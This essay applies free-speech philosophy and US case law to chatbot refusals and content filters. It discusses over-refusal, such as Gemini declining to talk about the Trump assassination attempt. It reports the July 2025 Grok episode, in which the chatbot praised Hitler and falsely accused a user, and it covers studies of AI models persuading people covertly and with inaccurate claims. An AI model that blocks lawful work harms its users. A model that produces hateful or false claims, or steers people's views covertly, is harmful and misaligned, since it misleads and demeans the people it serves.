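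The harder question is whether a company can violate a principle about governments. A friend who doesn't feel like discussing reparations doesn't infringe your autonomy. A company that refuses because you might come to believe the wrong thing is acting on the reason Scanlon ruled out, but without a government's power of enforcement, so its refusal is condescending but perhaps nothing worse.

Scanlon later gave up the argument. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he calls his appeal to autonomy a mistake because it was "implausibly broad". If false beliefs could never count as a reason for restricting speech, a government could not ban false advertising. He also complains that people use the word "autonomy" for too many different things.

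He proposes instead asking whose interests a restriction affects. Participants want ways to express themselves, audiences want information and opinion, and third parties benefit from a society with healthy politics and a lively culture. Governments must not suppress political speech to prevent false beliefs, because people have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and the power to suppress would plainly threaten that interest. Advertising law might not threaten it.

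Scanlon's later view suits chatbots better than his earlier one. The model has no interest in expression that needs protecting, but its users are an audience, and sometimes they are participants too. Under this view, developers can also treat different filters differently. Stopping a model from claiming that a herbal supplement cures cancer probably serves the audience, while stopping it from explaining the case for reparations leaves people less able to make up their minds. Withholding the model's own opinion does them little harm, since they can reason just as well without it.

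### What voters need to hear

Meiklejohn (1948), in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government*, took the traditional American town meeting as his model. Citizens meet to decide, for instance, whether to build a school. They can decide wisely only if they understand the alternatives, which they can't do if someone has kept one from them. So nobody may keep a view on a public question out of the meeting because they think it is false or dangerous. Meiklejohn's concern is "the minds of the hearers", and the aim is that "everything worth saying shall be said", even if not everyone gets to speak.

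Meiklejohn's argument for free speech doesn't require the speaker to be a voter, so it doesn't exclude a machine on that ground. He objected to an order by the US Attorney General that barred certain foreign visitors from discussing public policy without special permission. Those visitors couldn't vote, but he was concerned about what American citizens would fail to hear.

Unlike a human visitor to a town meeting, a language model doesn't get tired. It can write a million posts for reparations and a million against without believing any of them, and a town meeting could not function if it had to hear them all. Meiklejohn dealt with a small version of this problem. He wrote that if twenty like-minded citizens agree on an argument and one of them reads it out, it would be ludicrous for the other nineteen to read it again, and the chair should stop them. The chair may also limit speaking time,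 but may not deny a side a hearing because of its views.

By this standard, voters have a strong claim to a full explanation of each side, some claim to a well-written post for a position that few people can put into words, and almost no claim to the thousandth copy of that post. Refusing the subject would also turn away users who want only one post, so a developer worried about mass posting could instead limit how much political text an account produces, whichever side the text takes.

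Meiklejohn also thought that voters need to hear a view if it is "responsibly entertained by anyone". An AI system's answer can meet this condition, because some person must hold the view seriously but whoever recites it need not. A position that a model made up and nobody holds does not meet it.

The argument's main weakness is its narrow scope. Scanlon gives the example of a state that bans the film *Brokeback Mountain* for presenting homosexuality favourably. The ban would be wrong even if no law or vote depended on the film, because people also shape their society's customs and decide how to live. Many sensitive questions users ask chatbots, such as those about faith or sex, also concern customs or how to live rather than laws or votes. A defence of answering them has to rest on Mill's arguments or on Scanlon's account of audience interests.

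Meiklejohn's picture of a town meeting suggests that a model should be cautious about giving its own opinions. A chatbot at the meeting would be something like the clerk who hands out the papers. Everyone benefits if the clerk can summarise each proposal fairly. But if he also advised every voter how to vote, he would have more influence than any of the speakers, even though the voters never gave him that job.

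### Distrust of whoever decides

Schauer rejected most of the traditional arguments. Self-fulfilment, for example, gives no special reason to protect speech, because travelling the world or changing jobs every year may fulfil people too. He found a negative argument most persuasive. Anyone with power to suppress speech has to judge which speech is false or harmful. Governments have often judged badly, so it is safer to deny them the power, even though some speech does real damage. This argument holds even if truth doesn't win in the end and speech does nobody any good, as long as the people judging speech do it badly.

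Companies aren't obviously better than governments at judging which opinions deserve a hearing. A developer wants to avoid bad headlines and stay on good terms with regulators and customers, and those aims don't make it a good judge of opinions about reparations, for example. But a developer can't fine or imprison anyone, and it may lose customers to a competitor if it judges badly.

A bigger problem for the argument is that a government can leave a debate alone, while a developer has to train its model to respond somehow. Every choice of training text or instruction to raters will favour something, so a developer can't follow the advice not to decide.

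Distrust of companies as judges can still help a company choose among rules, because some rules require fewer judgements than others. A rule that the model should explain any view people hold requires the company to judge only whether the explanation is accurate. A rule that it should argue for any lawful position also requires the company to decide what counts as manipulation or as a false accusation against a real person. If the model is to state its own opinions, the company has to decide, through training, the right answer on abortion, reparations and every other disputed issue. Someone who distrusts companies as judges should therefore want the model to explain views freely, but should also want a filter that stops it from stating its own opinions.

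How cautious the rule should be depends on which mistakes matter more. Schauer compared the problem to the criminal law maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. Yudof points out that this ratio is a value judgement that data cannot establish. He adds that even when the moral case for protecting some speech is close, a firm rule can be wise because fallible people will apply it. A refused user suffers far less than a convicted innocent, so ten to one may be too high for a chatbot. But a developer chooses some ratio when it sets a classifier's threshold, even if it doesn't think of it that way.

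Public support for restrictions doesn't answer the distrust argument, even if the public seems a better judge than companies or governments, because people can want a filter without trusting whoever runs it. *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, published by the American free speech group FIRE, describes a survey of 33 countries. Fewer than half of respondents in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Yet in FIRE's own poll of May 2025, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. Mill went further, and thought suppression "as noxious, or more noxious" when the public approves of it.

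### The user as author

The arguments so far treat people as listeners, but someone who asks a model for a post calling for reparations wants to speak. People have long used help to do this, from dictionaries to speechwriters, and a chatbot is another form of help. If a developer withholds it from people with one opinion, the developer burdens their speech, even if the model has no views of its own to express.

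*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) develops the idea that a model's output is an extension of the user's own speech, and notes that this holds even when the tool is unpredictable. The article from FIRE similarly calls generative AI a powerful but neutral tool, so that any harm lies in how people use it. "Neutral" is an overstatement, given how much of a model's behaviour its developer has chosen. But the argument that output is the user's speech depends on the user being its author, not on the tool being neutral.

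A user's claim to be the author of an AI system's answer is stronger in some cases than in others. A man who types eight words and posts the four hundred that come back has a weak claim, because he contributed only the request and the decision to post. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view that speaking helps people develop a mental life of their own, and pasting an answer does little toward that. But Brown also argues that free speech gets most of its value from communication, from being heard and understood by others, and a good editor helps with that. A nurse who knows what she thinks about staffing laws but writes badly gains a lot from a model that turns her notes into a letter to the newspaper, and her claim to authorship is strong. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concedes that very capable models may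 have more control over the output than their users do.

Even if the user is the author, a chatbot doesn't silence her by declining to help. Brown notes that philosophers usually treat free speech as a negative right, which protects people from interference but doesn't entitle them to assistance. A speechwriter may turn down a client, who may still give a speech. Brown does argue that a social media platform interferes with speech when it hides a post without removing it. But in that case the platform has made something the user already published hard to find. When a chatbot declines to write a post, the user can still write and publish it herself.

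The objection largely succeeds, because nobody has a right to a ghostwriter. But a company that offers to write anything for anyone and then refuses to write for one side of a lawful dispute still treats its customers unfairly. This complaint gets stronger as models move into ordinary software, such as the search, word processors and email that Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt mention. A word processor that corrected grammar except in letters about abortion would feel much more like interference than a speechwriter's refusal does, though the user could still keep typing.

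This argument supports requests to argue a position more strongly than the other five, which support them only in part. It does not support requests for the model's opinion, because a user who has to ask for an opinion is not its author.

### A few models, very many users

When an editor rejects an article on reparations, the writer can try thousands of other editors, but a rule in a popular chatbot applies to every conversation it has. According to Barthold, 60% of Americans use AI to look things up, including close to three in four of those under thirty. If a handful of models answer most of their questions, each developer's rules about what to leave out act somewhat like rules for the whole public. The developer then owes the public better reasons for those rules than an ordinary business owes for choosing what to sell.

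Philosophers have made this argument about social media. Brown cites Seth Lazar's view that large platforms exercise law-like power over their users' speech, and quotes Matthew Kramer, who holds that a company has no duty to run a public forum but must observe the neutrality that free speech requires while it runs one. Kramer's argument doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, because their users don't address each other there. A chatbot is more like the only reference library in town. A librarian has no duty to write leaflets for the patrons, but would be abusing the position by removing the books on one side of a public question.

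Chatbot users can switch to another chatbot, but how much that helps depends on whether its rules are different. In early 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt found that all the chatbots they tested refused to write posts against transgender women taking part in women's tournaments, so switching between major products did not help. By the autumn of 2025, Grok 4 was writing every post that their think tank requested, and several rivals wrote most of them. Switching now works fairly well for people who want a post written, but Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt warn that refusals may drive people to chatbots that specialise in hateful content.

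Users also have to know that something is missing before they go elsewhere, and soft suppression hides the omission. If a user asks what people think about reparations and the answer leaves out the most persuasive argument on one side, the user has no reason to look further. Competition therefore gives the least protection to requests for explanation, which Mill, Scanlon and Meiklejohn give the most reason to protect. With Western developers, the greater danger is that a model will explain a view badly without anyone noticing, rather than refuse to explain it.

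Concentration also makes a model's own opinions more worrying. A newspaper columnist who favours reparations competes with columnists who don't. A single chatbot with a settled opinion would repeat it to millions of people in private conversations, where no opponent could reply. Research would have to show whether this changes what people believe, but a developer has reason to be careful while that remains unknown.

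If concentration is the problem, there are remedies besides requiring each company to be neutral. For social media, Brown suggests antitrust measures or public grants to create forums that run on different algorithms, and warns that letting states choose a platform's algorithm would invite abuse. A dozen widely used chatbots with visibly different rules would make the concentration argument much weaker, and no official would have to decide what any of them must write.

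## What good reasons could a developer have to withhold lawful content?

A company may have a good reason to refuse a request for a lawful essay, and the arguments for free speech are compatible with some refusals. Preventing harm justifies withholding only the answers that would cause it. Withholding an answer because it is controversial is much harder to defend, since the only reason is that people object to it.

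### Lawful speech that injures

American law permits a good deal of speech that harms people, including hate speech that stops short of incitement. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended laws against such speech in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He imagines a Muslim man walking with his two children in New Jersey who sees a sign telling people not to serve Muslims or let them in. Waldron argues that even if nobody attacks the family, the sign weakens the assurance people need that shops, schools and strangers will treat them as ordinary members of society. He calls this social standing dignity. The sign also shows people who hate Muslims that others share their views.

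Waldron separates dignity from offence. An attack on Islam may wound a believer deeply, but he would protect people's standing as citizens, not their beliefs. A developer who accepts his argument has reason to refuse a post urging shops to turn Muslims away, but not an essay arguing that Islam is false. The post about transgender athletes is harder to classify. It concerns who may enter a competition, which people can dispute without denying anyone's standing, though a thousand sneering posts like it might together undermine transgender people's standing.

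Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, objected that a government that silences bigots loses some of its right to make them obey laws against discrimination, because they never had a fair chance to argue against those laws. This objection is serious when applied to a ban, but much weaker against a chatbot's refusal, since the bigot can still write the post himself. A better reply to the developer is that Waldron was writing about what people see in public. A paragraph that one user reads alone on a phone doesn't take away anyone's assurance, and a teacher may need it to understand what an antisemitic conspiracy theory claims. Waldron's argument applies to text that users mean to publish, and most clearly to a chatbot that publishes its own replies.

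False health claims can injure people more directly. In June 2025 Elon Musk asked users of X, his social network, for "politically incorrect" facts that his company xAI could use to train its chatbot, Grok. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths. If a chatbot repeated these claims, a parent who believed it might smoke in the nursery or skip a child's vaccine. But the danger comes from the chatbot presenting the claims as true, and the developer can prevent that without making it refuse to discuss the subject.

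Developers can also point to scale, which is a reason to work harder on their answers but doesn't settle whether to give them. Suppose a careless answer about a symptom leads one reader in a million to put off treatment. A columnist with ten thousand readers can ignore that risk, but a developer whose model gives the answer a hundred million times should expect a hundred delays. The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If a frank answer sends one reader in a million to a doctor in time, refusing to give it a hundred million times means a hundred people miss early treatment.

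### Grok in July 2025

Grok replies in public when X users tag it in a thread, so its mistakes are the kind that worried Waldron. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. They also told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated.

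On Tuesday 8 July, Grok began praising Hitler. It called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character, and wrote "every damn time" about a Jewish surname. When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also accused the owner of an X account of celebrating children's deaths in the Texas floods, apparently based on a years-old video of someone else. That day xAI deleted the instruction about political incorrectness, and Grok stopped giving text replies. The company said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which amounts to adding an output filter.

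A few days later, xAI blamed Grok's Nazi rhetoric on some old instructions rather than on its permission to be politically incorrect. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that, according to the company, an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored these instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and keep its reply engaging. A model that copies the tone of the posts it answers will tend to produce neo-Nazi rhetoric in a neo-Nazi's thread.

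xAI had an interest in blaming stray code rather than a policy it had chosen. Still, the timing fits its account, since the permission had been in force for a day or more before the worst posts and the old instructions for only hours. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, had already doubted that the deleted line was to blame. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* he called a change in training more likely, and said he would have wanted a hate speech detector running in any case.

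xAI soon gave the permission back. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a passage in the system prompt of Grok 4, the next model, that allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. Such openness doesn't have to produce extremism. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers tested how six systems answered a user who said that history judges the Nazis too harshly. Grok condemned Nazism as strongly as the scale allowed at every turn, as did GPT, Claude and Gemma. Only two of the 2,608 answers on the topic were refusals. The Grok models that wrote nearly everything in other audits were not necessarily the same version, but their maker clearly didn't need a ban on contested subjects to get a firm answer about Hitler.

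The episode supports withholding some lawful speech. Many of the posts were probably legal in the United States, but they publicly told Jews that they did not belong. Nobody had asked for some of them, so the developer can't defend those as something a reader wanted to know or a user wanted to say. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) reports that Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, responded that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". The case for withholding the posts doesn't depend on his claim, because Waldron's argument would also apply if a human columnist had written them.

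### Talking people round

Developers also have reason to worry about how persuasive a model can be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The average conversation moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

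The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Prompting them to give information worked better than prompting them to appeal to the listener's moral values, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion, because telling one model to make things up produced more of them without making it more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing claims starts using less reliable ones.

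Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models out-persuaded elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The advantage seems to come from how much and how fast the models write, since models limited to human speed and length only tied with specially coached debaters. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false claims.

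Models can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions, which raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, so large effects on opinion in other experiments may poorly predict what people will do.

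The effects on opinion also fade. In the study that tested debaters and canvassers, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. All these experiments also paid people to sit through the conversation, an incentive that ordinary chatbot users don't have.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single, openly persuasive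 conversation at the end. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

The hidden campaign had few chances to bring up basic income. Forty per cent of the people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect among them was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment covered one policy, and the chatbot was supposed to raise it at most once in a relevant session, so a pushier company might achieve more. But a pushier chatbot is easier to notice, as xAI found in May 2025 when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball.

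Persuasion is a danger, then, chiefly when someone uses a model on people who are willing to keep talking to it, such as voters exchanging texts with a campaign. A user who asks for an essay on immigration is different because he chose the subject and the side. The essay could persuade others if he publishes it, though less strongly than a conversation would. In the 2025 experiments, a fixed 200-word message moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 10 or more. People have always written leaflets, and a reader who changes her mind because of true claims isn't harmed. False claims that she can't spot may harm her, but that is a reason to insist on accuracy for every side, on dull subjects as well as divisive ones.

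Refusing contested topics may even increase the risk of undue influence. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by training a second model to pick its best replies. If the big developers refused these topics, a determined campaign could therefore manage without them, while ordinary users would lose their help. After the 2026 experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also warned that even if both sides have equal access to the best models, the companies that supply them can tilt the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A developer worried about undue influence should be wary of making that choice.

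### A company's own convictions

A developer can have good reason to withhold lawful content even when it would harm no one. A printer may turn away a pamphlet whose politics she finds vile, and people who work for AI developers may likewise object in conscience to building something that writes well for causes they despise. Their case is stronger than the printer's because a chatbot composes the words rather than just reproducing them. How far American law protects a company's choice as a form of editing is a separate question, but it would be morally strange to require a company to let its product argue for any cause at all.

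However, the fact that nobody should force the company to write the essay doesn't give it a reason to refuse. Nobody should force a man to greet his neighbour either, but he may still be wrong to snub him. The company has to explain what is wrong with the view. If its own disapproval is all it can point to, it is withholding the essay only because of controversy.

It is also often unclear whose conviction it is. The thousands of employees and investors in a large company rarely agree about abortion or reparations, so the view that prevails may be the owner's. The *New York Times* tested this with Grok by asking it 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that by 11 July 2025 the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while about a third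 had moved to the left. A version for businesses, without those instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

A magazine can reflect its editor's politics without wronging anyone because its readers know what they are buying. A developer that refuses or slants answers out of conviction owes its customers the same openness, and if it promises neutrality, it has a much weaker claim to act on those convictions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that some of xAI's changes to Grok followed Musk's own complaints, while he described Grok as committed to political neutrality.

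### Staying out of politics

A company with customers in every party may prefer to stay out of politics. Referees and civil servants keep quiet about their views so that everyone can trust them, and a chatbot might be designed to do the same. Google avoided politics more than its rivals did. In March 2024, just before India announced its general election, Google began restricting Gemini's answers about elections "out of an abundance of caution", as TechCrunch reported. After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump that July, a reporter asked Gemini about the shooting. According to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*, Gemini replied, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now."

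Google has since dropped at least part of this policy. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Google vice president Richardson (2026) wrote that the company was adding polling places, registration deadlines and live results to the Gemini app, but she did not say whether the app would also discuss candidates. The underlying models can discuss politicians, since Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and satirical poem that the Oversight Board requested in March 2026. Those requests bypassed the app, where Google may still apply stricter rules. Google's search product may have become more cautious. *AI and Elections*, by the American election group States United, reports that "Google AI" began replacing written summaries with lists of links about 2 February 2026, apparently more often for election questions than for others.

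The best argument for abstaining is that chatbots make factual errors about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a Forum AI study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A voter who misses a deadline because of such an error is clearly harmed. Because the argument rests on harm, it applies more to a wrong date than to a summary of a candidate's positions. It will also weaken as models become more accurate.

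Abstention is a seriously flawed form of neutrality because silence doesn't affect everyone equally. Voters already know the incumbent, so a challenger loses more when a popular source of information won't describe the candidates. The company also has to decide what counts as politics, and Google's rule covered an attempted murder. Withholding facts about leaders also protects those in power. For much of 2024, according to FIRE, Google restricted Gemini's factual answers about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The Indian government had accused the company of breaking the law after Gemini said that some experts had characterised policies he was accused of implementing as fascist.

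It makes sense for a chatbot to decline to endorse a candidate, but much less sense for it to withhold a candidate's record, because people consult chatbots to find things out. Anthropic has chosen to have its models answer questions about parties and candidates, and its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) argues that models can help democracy if they answer such questions accurately and impartially.

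### Children, classrooms and customer service

A developer can also be justified in withholding lawful content because of who is asking or where the system is used. A shop can stop its refund chatbot from discussing abortion simply because the subject is irrelevant to refunds.

Children are a different case because arguments for free speech depend on listeners being able to weigh what they hear, and Mill excluded children from his. A nine-year-old who asks what happened at Auschwitz should get a true answer, with the detail and tone adjusted for her age. In schools, one teacher may want a model to argue both sides of gun control with her class, while another may want it to refuse so that his students write the essay themselves. Both have educational reasons that don't depend on the topic being controversial, and they can judge what suits their classes better than a developer can.

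Such a rule is hard to apply to a general product because the developer rarely knows who is typing. If it treats every user as a possible child, adults get a product for children. If it asks everyone for identification, people lose their privacy on the subjects where they most want it. A strict filter can also fail the young people it is meant to protect, since a fifteen-year-old with doubts about her family's religion may have nobody at home to ask. These reasons support letting a parent, school or business choose a filter for its own setting, but they are poor grounds for applying that filter to everybody.

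### What the public wants

A developer could also argue that it is only doing what people want. In a 33-country survey described by FIRE, no country had majority support for AI content that offends religion or insults the flag. The Future of Free Speech designed the survey, and the polling company YouGov and its partners carried it out in October 2024. The think tank argues for fewer restrictions, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the demand for them. Respondents weren't hostile to free speech either, since support for it, averaged over several issues, ranged from 54% to 88% across the countries.

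People seem to object to the use of AI as well as to the content itself. Latham reports that Jacob Mchangama, who directs the think tank, said most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow it through AI-generated content. Respondents liked deepfakes of politicians least, and FIRE notes that no more than 38% approved of them in any country. Unlike an insult to a flag, a deepfake has a victim, because it is a fabricated image or recording of a real person.

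Dworkin distinguished between what people want for themselves and what they want other people to have. A woman who would rather not read blasphemy can fairly expect the developer of a product she pays for to accommodate her, with a setting or a politer default. If she also wants the developer to stop her neighbour from getting a blasphemous poem, she is asking it to impose her taste on someone else. Asking people whether AI should produce such content at all mainly measures what they want for others. Their answers are also weak evidence of whether they object to explanations, since someone who opposes AI insulting her religion may not mind it explaining why atheists reject that religion.

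Majority disapproval is a reason based only on controversy, and a developer that accepted it would have to withhold more than insults. The same survey found that support for free speech is lower and more divided when the speech approves of homosexual relationships. Since 2021, people in India, Lebanon, South Africa, Mexico and the United States have become more willing to let their governments prevent such speech.

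## Can a filter on controversy treat all viewpoints alike?

A developer that withholds divisive material can say it takes no side, because it would withhold left-wing and right-wing material alike. American governments have often defended limits on speech in the same way, and the Supreme Court has usually rejected the defence. Its rulings bind governments, not companies, but much of its reasoning about how such rules work also applies to companies' rules.

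### Subjects and viewpoints

A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject or message, while a viewpoint-based rule treats one opinion on a subject worse than another. If a city bans election posters from its buses, the rule is based on subject, but if it bans only posters against the mayor, the rule is based on viewpoint.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) depended on this distinction. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, wanted to help those who hoped to reduce same-sex attraction. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law discriminated by viewpoint when applied to her conversations, and that the lower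 courts should have reviewed it far more strictly.

Courts presume that a content-based law is unconstitutional unless the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They are even stricter with viewpoint-based laws, which governments must nearly always avoid. Justice Elena Kagan explained in a separate opinion that such a law skews public debate by helping one side and suggests that officials acted out of hostility to the other. She added that a law about a subject may do neither. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on registering a living person's name as a trademark without that person's consent. The ban stopped a man from registering "Trump too small", but it would also have stopped a flattering slogan that used Trump's name.

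Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter in *Chiles*, argued that medicine can't be neutral. She said a state may stop a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less, even though this punishes one opinion about what the patient should eat. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. He thought a law from that era against telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them would probably have survived under Jackson's reasoning.

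Jackson's argument has some force for a chatbot that gives treatment advice, where the wrong answer can injure the person asking. But she confined it to the care of patients, and accepted that Chiles could give speeches and publish papers in favour of conversion therapy. Her argument would therefore not justify a filter that blocked essays on one side of that debate.

A rule can favour one side without naming it. In 1990, several white teenagers burned a cross on the lawn of the only black family in a Minnesota neighbourhood, according to *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* by Gillman, Graber and Whittington. The city of St. Paul charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court read the ordinance as covering only fighting words, which are insults that are likely to provoke immediate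 violence and that a state may ban.

The Supreme Court still struck down St. Paul's ordinance unanimously in 1992, though the justices disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority in *R. A. V. v. City of St. Paul* that the city could not single out fighting words on the topics it disliked most. He pointed out that the ordinance let a demonstrator hold up a sign insulting "anti-Catholic bigots" but not one insulting "papists". He wrote that the city had let one side of a debate "fight freestyle" while holding the other to the rules of boxing.

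OpenAI's rule against demeaning protected groups would similarly stop a vicious post about Muslims but not necessarily an equally vicious one about people who hate Muslims. Waldron's argument about dignity may justify treating the two posts differently. But a developer that relies on that argument is making a claim about harm and should not also claim to be neutral.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the justices disagreed over whether a rule excluded a subject or a viewpoint. The university paid outside printers for student publications, but refused to pay for a Christian paper because it promoted a belief "about a deity or an ultimate reality". Four justices thought the rule excluded a subject, religious advocacy, regardless of whether the writer was a Christian, a Muslim or an atheist. The other five noted that the paper ran articles on matters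 such as racism and eating disorders, which other student papers could discuss with university funding. They concluded that the university had excluded a religious viewpoint on those subjects.

The majority also rejected the idea that a rule is fair as long as it silences several sides. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that in such a case "the debate is skewed in multiple ways."

### Rules about offence

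Two trademark cases come closer to a filter on controversy because their rules depended on whether people would take offence. Simon Tam, an Asian-American musician, named his band The Slants to reclaim a slur. The federal trademark office refused to register the name, citing a law against registering marks that disparage people, institutions, beliefs or national symbols.

An examiner applying the law asked whether a substantial share of the group in question would find the name disparaging. According to the opinions published by FindLaw, the examiner's evidence included dictionaries, a performance cancelled because of the name, and complaints from bloggers and commenters. Neither Tam's purpose nor his membership in the group mattered.

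In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the government argued that a ban on registering disparaging trademarks was neutral because it protected everyone, Democrats and Republicans alike. All eight justices who took part disagreed, though they split into two groups of four over parts of the reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito conceded that the ban covered every side but found that it still discriminated, because "Giving offense is a viewpoint." He called it "a happy-talk clause" because it would have blocked "Down with racists" along with racist marks. Justice Anthony Kennedy compared it to a law under which people could praise public officials but not condemn them. An official's supporters could still say everything they wanted to under such a law, but critics could not.

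The government also argued that it did not object to Tam's message and was only responding to how others would receive it. The Federalist Society's *SCOTUS Declares that the PTO Is Not a Safe Space* quotes Kennedy's reply that a government restricting speech because of listeners' reactions is still showing hostility to the message, only "in a different guise".

Two years later, in *Iancu v. Brunetti*, the Court struck down a ban on "immoral or scandalous" trademarks. The owner of a clothing brand called FUCT had challenged it. Kagan wrote for the majority that the ban separated ideas "inducing societal nods of approval" from those "provoking offense and condemnation", as SCOTUSblog reported. For example, the trademark office had refused to register "Marijuana Cola" for drinks but had registered "Say no to drugs".

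Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have saved part of the law by reading "scandalous" to cover only obscenity, vulgarity and profanity (Hudson, 2019, *Iancu v. Brunetti*). That reading makes the ban far more neutral, since people of any opinion can choose whether to swear. A developer could likewise have a model avoid profanity by default without favouring anyone's politics. But the way people say something can be part of their message. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that California could not punish a man for wearing a jacket that read "Fuck the Draft", and a polite version would have expressed less anger.

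### The cost of a hostile crowd

Developers often worry less about offence itself than about the complaints and bad publicity it brings. Forsyth County, Georgia, defended a parade fee with a similar argument about costs. Gillman and colleagues recount in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* that civil rights marchers came to the overwhelmingly white county in 1987 and met a much larger crowd of opponents, including an affiliate of the white supremacist Nationalist Movement. The crowd turned violent and the police shut down the march.

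The county then passed an ordinance making demonstrators pay for permits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsyth County, Georgia v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) describes a fee of up to $1,000, which an administrator could adjust to cover the cost of keeping order. The Nationalist Movement challenged the ordinance when it wanted to hold a demonstration.

Five justices struck down the ordinance because, to estimate the cost of policing, the administrator had to consider what the marchers would say and how angry it would make people. The county said it cared only about the expense, but Justice Harry Blackmun replied, "Listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulation." Under the ordinance, the county could have charged a later civil rights march more because white supremacists were likely to attack it.

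The administrator had not used this power against the Nationalist Movement. According to the Federalist Society, a district court had found that the group's fee was based on neutral criteria such as the cost of processing the application. Karst (2000) notes in *Forsyth County, Georgia v. Nationalist Movement* that Chief Justice William Rehnquist and the other dissenters would have waited until the county set a fee because of someone's message. The majority objected to the power itself, because an official with so much discretion could raise the fee for groups he disliked and nobody could prove it.

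The case doesn't settle what police should do once a crowd turns on a speaker. If they stop the speech, they give the crowd what lawyers call a heckler's veto, and Justia's *Speech Plus* says the Court's position on this "remains unclear". But a chatbot's developer has a weaker excuse than the police for giving in, because a street fight can kill people, while a developer who faces complaints mostly loses money and goodwill.

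### Why controversy filters burden dissent

A text is controversial because of how people react to it. The sentence "Women should be able to vote" can be controversial in one century and widely accepted in another. To tell whether a post is controversial, a developer therefore has to find out or guess how many people would object and how strongly.

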